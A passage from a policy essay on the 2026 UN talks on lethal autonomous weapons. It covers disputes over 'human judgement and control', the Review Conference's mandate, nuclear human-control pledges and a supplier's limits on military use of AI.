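The cuts mostly concerned the work of engineers and ministries. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that Russia, the United States and others insisted on removing references to design and development, ethical considerations, predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. The December draft had also lacked the words "predictability" and "traceability", and participants at a January consultation had asked to restore them, according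 to *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* by the disarmament monitoring group Reaching Critical Will. Both words were back in the draft by September but were then removed.

Their loss also makes control harder for commanders. If nobody can trace why the machine attacked a harvester, the commander cannot conduct the kind of investigation that Miller treats as part of responsible command.

The ICRC also regretted that the final text left out a ban on weapons with unpredictable effects, despite wide support for one. The December draft had included a similar clause, on effects that people cannot anticipate and limit. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group, told the preparatory meeting that the risk-reduction measures still require people to be able to understand a weapon's use and expected effects. This guidance is useful, but a state can ignore it more easily than a prohibition.

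### What the text leaves out

The text does not specify how political leaders or strategic commanders should choose target sets, set a casualty cut-off value or delegate target engagement authority. It requires a responsible chain of command but sets no rank for the person who must make the legal assessment. A general or a lieutenant could satisfy the clause, though they would probably have very different information and face different pressures.

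Some of this is reasonable, because a treaty about a type of weapon is an odd place to regulate the decision to go to war, and few governments would let other states decide which of their officers may approve an attack. But states could add a narrower rule, such as requiring a senior commander to authorise long missions near towns, without regulating the rest of the chain of command.

The gap on decision support comes from how paragraph 25 defines the weapons the text covers. Before the group adopted the report, In den Bosch recorded how states should read that paragraph. According to the United Nations transcript, a weapon falls outside the definition if the people planning, deciding upon or carrying out the attack have themselves determined the specific target or group of targets, such as a particular enemy formation. It falls inside if people give it only a category of target and it selects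 the objects to attack.

This largely settles the problem of the Brimstone missile. The text does not apply when an operator fires at a particular line of tanks, but it applies when the operator fires into a kill box. The distinction is close to the one Amoroso and Tamburrini drew, and it depends on what the weapon can do rather than what its maker designed it for.

But the Tomahawk that hit the school in Minab also falls outside the text's scope, since people had given it the building's coordinates. A bomb aimed at a house after an officer spent 20 seconds approving a name that Lavender had proposed would fall outside it too. In both cases a person formally chose the target, so the text's safeguards against automation bias would not apply, even though automation bias could do the most harm when a person is making that choice.

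SIPRI (2025) warned that states might be missing a chance to align the weapons talks with wider discussions on military AI. Those discussions have produced some rules on decision support. In 2023 the United States launched a political declaration on military AI, which dozens of states have endorsed. It covers decision-support systems as well as weapons. Under the declaration, senior officials should oversee high-consequence uses, and armed forces should train users against automation bias. The declaration is not legally binding, and it sets no minimum for how carefully someone must examine a proposed target.

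### Judgement, control or care

The December draft called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". States could accept the phrase partly because they read it differently. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, the chair had asked in 2025 whether it allowed people to exercise control indirectly, before a system selects its target. If it does, a commander could comply by limiting where and for how long the system operates; otherwise, someone has to be involved when the weapon finds a target, such as a vehicle.

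In March 2026 the American delegation rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. According to the Lieber Institute, the United States argues that IHL already demands human judgement where it matters, that no fixed threshold suits every weapon and mission, and that commanders remain accountable in any case. It also fears that its forces would be at a disadvantage if they followed fixed standards and their enemies did not.

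The point about fixed thresholds is sound but has little force against this phrase, because "context-appropriate" already lets the standard vary. The more important difference is that "control" concerns what people can make the weapon do or stop it from doing, while "good faith" and "care" concern the user's state of mind and conduct. Prosecutors accepted that Colonel Klein gave his order at Kunduz in good faith, but that did not protect the villagers beside the tankers. Similarly, an honest and careful officer could launch a weapon that no one can limit once conditions change.

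In September the chair changed the wording to "control and human judgment" as a compromise. Israel supported the new word order because the old one might suggest continuous human control over the weapon. It said people could exercise judgment through design, mission planning and the decision to activate the system. Human Rights Watch wanted "human" before both nouns, since "control" alone might include control by software. Portugal had made a similar point. Greece accepted the change because it thought the text made clear that humans exercise the control.

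Singapore objected to a different proposal, under which people would "retain the capacity to give effect to that judgment throughout the operation". Its delegate pointed out that an air-defence crew may have only seconds and could not intervene meaningfully. For the 72-hour tank hunt, though, an army would need a reliable link to the machine and someone watching it for three days, or it would have to send the machine on shorter missions. Singapore's example supports an exception for fast defensive weapons better than it supports dropping the requirement for all weapons.

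The ICRC took a position between these. It told the group that IHL requires people to control a weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, but not necessarily to control the weapon directly. On this view, a commander could control the tank-hunting machine in advance, but only if its area and duration of operation were limited enough to make its effects foreseeable.

States also disagreed about whether the listed measures were compulsory. Canada did not regard them as cumulative obligations, while the ICRC and Egypt wanted all of them to apply to every autonomous weapon, though the details could vary. Bangladesh warned that phrases such as "can limit" and "taking into account" would make the safeguards optional. Whether the measures are compulsory may matter more than the choice between "judgement" and "control", because a commander under pressure needs to know if a time limit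 is mandatory.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

The treaty's members met in Geneva from 16 November to decide what to do with the elements. Support for a binding treaty had grown. In a General Assembly committee in October, 163 states voted for a draft resolution urging the treaty's members to start negotiations. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against, and nine states, including China, abstained. At the conference, campaigners counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, according to the legal news service Jurist.

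The proposals differed mainly in what the experts should write and by when, as 日本時事新聞 sets out from the conference documents.

| Proposal | What the experts would write | Deadline | Meetings |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 days a year |
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | A new protocol | Draft by the 2027 annual meeting | 25 days in 2027 |
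| Text in the conference papers | A new protocol | Draft by the 2028 annual meeting | 15 days a year |
| Decision | An instrument whose legal nature is open | Report to the 2028 annual meeting | 10 days a year |

Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reports that the majority gave way on the last night. A "framework protocol" became a "protocol", and then an instrument with binding and non-binding elements. At about two in the morning, the text still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and by half past three the experts' task was to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". Reuters' *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026) also reports that some formal meetings had been cancelled because Russia objected to the rules of procedure.

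The word "elaborate" does not necessarily rule out a treaty. The UN General Assembly used the same verb when it set up the committee that wrote the 2024 convention on cybercrime, which is meant to bind its parties. The loss of "protocol" and "prohibitions and restrictions" is a bigger setback for the treaty's supporters, because the experts can now finish their task without banning or restricting anything.

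The conference endorsed the September elements. The experts must now turn them into a complete document and will recommend whether members should adopt it as a binding protocol. The Swiss government called this a significant step forward, while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate. Both descriptions are fair. Any of the 128 members can still block the result.

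Supporters could instead negotiate outside the convention, as states did for anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. Such a treaty could contain much stronger rules, but it would bind only the states that joined. Until one route succeeds, how much human control a particular mission requires depends on existing law and each country's policy.

### Human control over nuclear weapons

Governments have been more willing to make commitments about the highest-level decision, whether to use nuclear weapons. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France committed to keeping human control and involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use them, but Russia did not join either statement.

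The word "informing" makes the 2022 commitment considerably wider than what Biden and Xi wanted. Suppose an AI system reports incoming missiles and a president has ten minutes to respond. If the president decides alone based on that report, a human has controlled the decision, as Biden and Xi wanted. The three Western states also promised to involve people in critical steps that produce the warning.

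A false alarm in September 1983 shows why those steps matter. A Soviet early-warning computer reported five American missiles, but the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported a malfunction instead of an attack, partly because he doubted that the United States would start a nuclear war with so few. Petrov had no authority to launch missiles, but he could stop a false report from reaching those who did.

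The 2022 commitment therefore covers decision support at the strategic level, unlike the UN weapons text. But neither statement is a treaty, and other states have no practical way to check what software a country uses in its warning centres. The United States removed a similar nuclear pledge from an early version of its declaration on military AI before other states endorsed the declaration in November 2023.

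### Limits set by a supplier

In early 2026, Anthropic, a private company outside the chain of command, tried to limit military use of its AI models. It refused to license them for mass domestic surveillance, or for fully autonomous lethal weapons at least until the models were good enough. The Pentagon wanted access for "any lawful use". The Canadian research institute CIGI's commentary *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* describes how relations then collapsed and the government moved to cut Anthropic off from military contractors. American forces still relied on Anthropic's model Claude, through Maven, during the campaign against Iran.

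The Pentagon's best argument is about legitimacy, since voters can remove a government that uses weapons badly but not a company's managers. Commanders also need to know that a supplier will not withdraw a tool during a war. Anthropic had a good argument about competence, because a developer may know better than its customer where a model fails. Under Directive 3000.09 the Pentagon would test for such failures itself, but it can also waive the senior review and rewrite the directive. It cannot change a contract without the other party's agreement.

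A supplier that accepts "any lawful use" also gives up the power to insist on the kind of restraint that governments often show when they forbid lawful attacks for reasons of policy. OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon after the dispute referred to existing policy requirements for human control, according to the Lieber Institute. The value of such a reference depends on whether the contract applies the policy in force at signing or whatever policy the Pentagon later adopts.

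A supplier's refusal works much like a national red card in a coalition. It keeps the company's product out of an operation, but it prevents the operation only if no other supplier will help. Anthropic's limit on weapons also did not cover most of the targeting process. Claude could help staff assess intelligence and plan strikes in Iran without breaching that limit, because a person still approved the targets.
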